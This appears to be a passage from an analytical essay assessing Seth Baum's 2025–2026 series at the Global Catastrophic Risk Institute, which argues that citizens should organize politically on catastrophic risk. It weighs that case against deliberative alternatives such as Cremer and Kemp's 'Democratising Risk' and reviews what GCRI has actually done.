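Organizing does not remove the influence of money, since a company can pay for a campaign that looks like a citizens' movement. GCRI also depends on a few wealthy donors, and it would need other funding to be fully independent of the moneyed interests it wants citizens to resist.

The October 2025 article on government procedure includes a critique of "abundance", the view that governments should remove rules and delays that prevent them from building enough homes and infrastructure. Some of those rules let citizens object, but a formal right to comment may give them little power. The Federation of American Scientists (2008), discussing a National Academies study of environmental decisions, reports that public participation depends on agencies committing to use the results, and that the power to define the questions is critical. It suggests that these conclusions may also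 apply to security policy.

Suppose an agency has already decided to build a nuclear waste store and asks residents only where to put it. The residents can influence the location but not the decision that matters most to them. A movement that had organized earlier might have made the agency consider whether to build the store at all.

Baum's July 2026 article is about how citizens come together to build that kind of power. According to Meyer's *How to Save the World* (2025), a history of movements against nuclear weapons, urgent policy problems do not by themselves get citizens involved. Meyer finds that these movements rise and fall with changes in politics and technology, but also depend on activists who keep working when few people are paying attention. This supports Baum's case for organizing before the next crisis, though it also means that years of work may produce no movement.

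### When citizens are wrong or divided

The nuclear power example exposes a difficulty in Baum's argument. Opponents of reactors did much of what he recommends, but he thinks they wanted the wrong thing. He replies that whether the outcome is good depends on what citizens fight for, and that technical expertise can inform that choice.

But movements also simplify. *How to Save the World* finds that four American campaigns on nuclear weapons, including the freeze, attracted attention by offering "overly simple remedies". A freeze would have stopped the production of new weapons but left existing ones on alert, so it would not have directly addressed the false alarms in GCRI's 2013 model. Based on that model, GCRI suggested keeping missile submarines away from the other country's coast, which is harder to turn into a slogan. Experts who join a movement may have to accept a popular demand that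 is only roughly right.

They may also lose influence with people on the other side. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so support from both parties matters. A proposal might have the support of 55% of voters in each of two equally sized parties. If a campaign raises support to 90% in one party and lowers it to 20% in the other, average support is still 55%, but the proposal may have lost the senators it needed.

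Baum does not address this problem in his July 2026 statement. It matters in practice for GCRI, which calls itself nonpartisan, because he also calls the Trump administration "a major problem" in the statement. Republicans may now trust his risk estimates less, even on subjects such as asteroids, which have little to do with party politics. Staying neutral might not have protected GCRI's influence either, if officials were already ignoring its advice.

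### Dangers that are technical or urgent

Some measures depend on details that few citizens have time to learn, or that experts cannot safely publish. Explaining exactly how a pathogen could be made more dangerous, for example, might help someone do it. Officials need private technical advice in such cases, and Baum does not say that experts should stop giving it. He says that he and his colleagues have made many valuable contributions, and he wants expertise to inform citizen advocacy. Expert advice and citizen advocacy seem compatible, since Drell advised Congress and the White House and also wrote in favour of an active public constituency for arms control.

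Urgency is a harder problem for Baum's approach. The Effective Altruism essay *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* agrees with him that more technical research is not the main need, but argues that advocates should talk to the world's most influential policymakers. It estimates that most of the top 100 to 1,000 have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. Ten advocates, each holding two such meetings a week, could speak to 1,000 people in about a year, whereas a mass movement might take much longer to build.

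Persuading officials one at a time is fast, but it leaves them without public support if an industry later pressures them to change their minds. Baum's approach could provide that support. If a dangerous AI system were months away, though, private meetings would probably have to come first.

In *Existential risk and equal political liberty*, Porter and Gibbons (2024) also doubt that democracy always minimizes existential risk, and they argue that nobody knows which political system would. They use John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose the principles of a just society without knowing their own position in it. Porter and Gibbons think such people would care greatly about avoiding extinction, so they would have reason not to require democracy and to allow experiments with other systems.

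Their argument challenges anyone who supports democracy only because it reduces catastrophic risk. Baum also has other reasons for wanting to strengthen democracy, and he treats its loss as one of two fundamental threats to the United States. Uncertainty about which system is safest is also a weak reason to abandon an existing democracy, because citizens might be unable to get it back if the new system failed.

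Citizens' assemblies, in which a representative group of citizens learns about an issue and makes recommendations, provide some evidence that the public can take long-term dangers seriously. The Effective Altruism Forum post *democratic resilience* describes a review which found that climate assemblies in the European Union generally recommended much stricter measures than their governments had adopted. Stricter measures are not always better, and the post identifies no assembly on global catastrophic risk. But the climate assemblies are evidence that ordinary people do not always reject costly precautions.

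### Cremer and Kemp's different remedy

Carla Zoe Cremer, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had criticized their own field before Baum began his series. In *Democratising Risk*, first published in 2021, they argued that researchers should separate ethical views about humanity's future from the analysis of how catastrophes happen. They also wanted more varied approaches, the latest risk assessment methods and more democratic policy recommendations.

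They are partly concerned about "response risk", the possibility that measures against a catastrophe will themselves do harm. For example, a government might use the threat of a pandemic or rogue AI to justify powers it never gives up. In the 2024 book version of *Democratising Risk*, they call on scholars to state their moral and factual assumptions openly and to democratize the field's judgement.

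Baum, like Cremer and Kemp, objects to a small group of experts shaping policy without the public. Cremer and Kemp want citizens to deliberate and help judge which risks are acceptable and what to do about them. Baum instead wants citizens to organize and fight for policies, with experts informing their choice of goals. His approach therefore leaves experts with more influence over which policies are considered good, and a movement could end up campaigning for the experts' priorities.

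Deliberation would address the nuclear power problem more directly, because participants would hear evidence about coal and reactors before deciding what they wanted. It would help less if a government ignored their conclusions, as the gap between climate assemblies and national policies shows. Citizens could first deliberate about what to demand and then organize to win it.

Another small organization in the field, the British charity Odyssean Institute, has adopted the deliberative approach. Its *Trustees' Annual Report* (2025) lists establishing citizens' assemblies among the charity's purposes, along with research on the risk of civilizational collapse.

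### What GCRI has done so far

GCRI is poorly equipped to organize a mass movement because it has a tiny team and no local branches. It also cannot legally help elect better politicians, which is one of the methods Baum recommends. According to GCRI, its fiscal sponsor is tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Such charities may do some lobbying but cannot support or oppose candidates.

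A small institute can still provide a movement with ideas. The nuclear freeze campaign grew out of a proposal by Randall Forsberg, a researcher who founded a small institute in Massachusetts. Peace groups, churches and local activists then did most of the organizing. Baum could contribute in a similar way. He proposes that experts contribute to organizing, which does not require GCRI to lead it.

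The documented changes at GCRI are mostly in its subjects and audience. GCRI turned to public scholarship in January 2023, more than two years before the series. In October 2025 Baum launched two YouTube channels, one for his own views and one for GCRI's introductions to catastrophic risk. By January 2026 his videos also covered housing costs and government bailouts for AI companies. The videos can reach people who would never read a risk analysis journal, but watching them does not connect viewers with one another or give them anything to do together.

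GCRI has also kept up its work for professionals. According to Baum's *Bio*, over seven years its advising programme has supported more than 300 students and professionals pursuing careers in the field. Specialists in military affairs and international security co-wrote the August 2026 report on militaries with Baum.

Baum's website lists no citizens' campaign, local group or partnership with an organizing body that GCRI has started because of the series. His article on organizing appeared only on 1 July 2026, so GCRI has had little time to start one. Partnering with an existing citizens' group would be a realistic next step for an institute of this size, and would test whether its technical knowledge helps people who are already organized.
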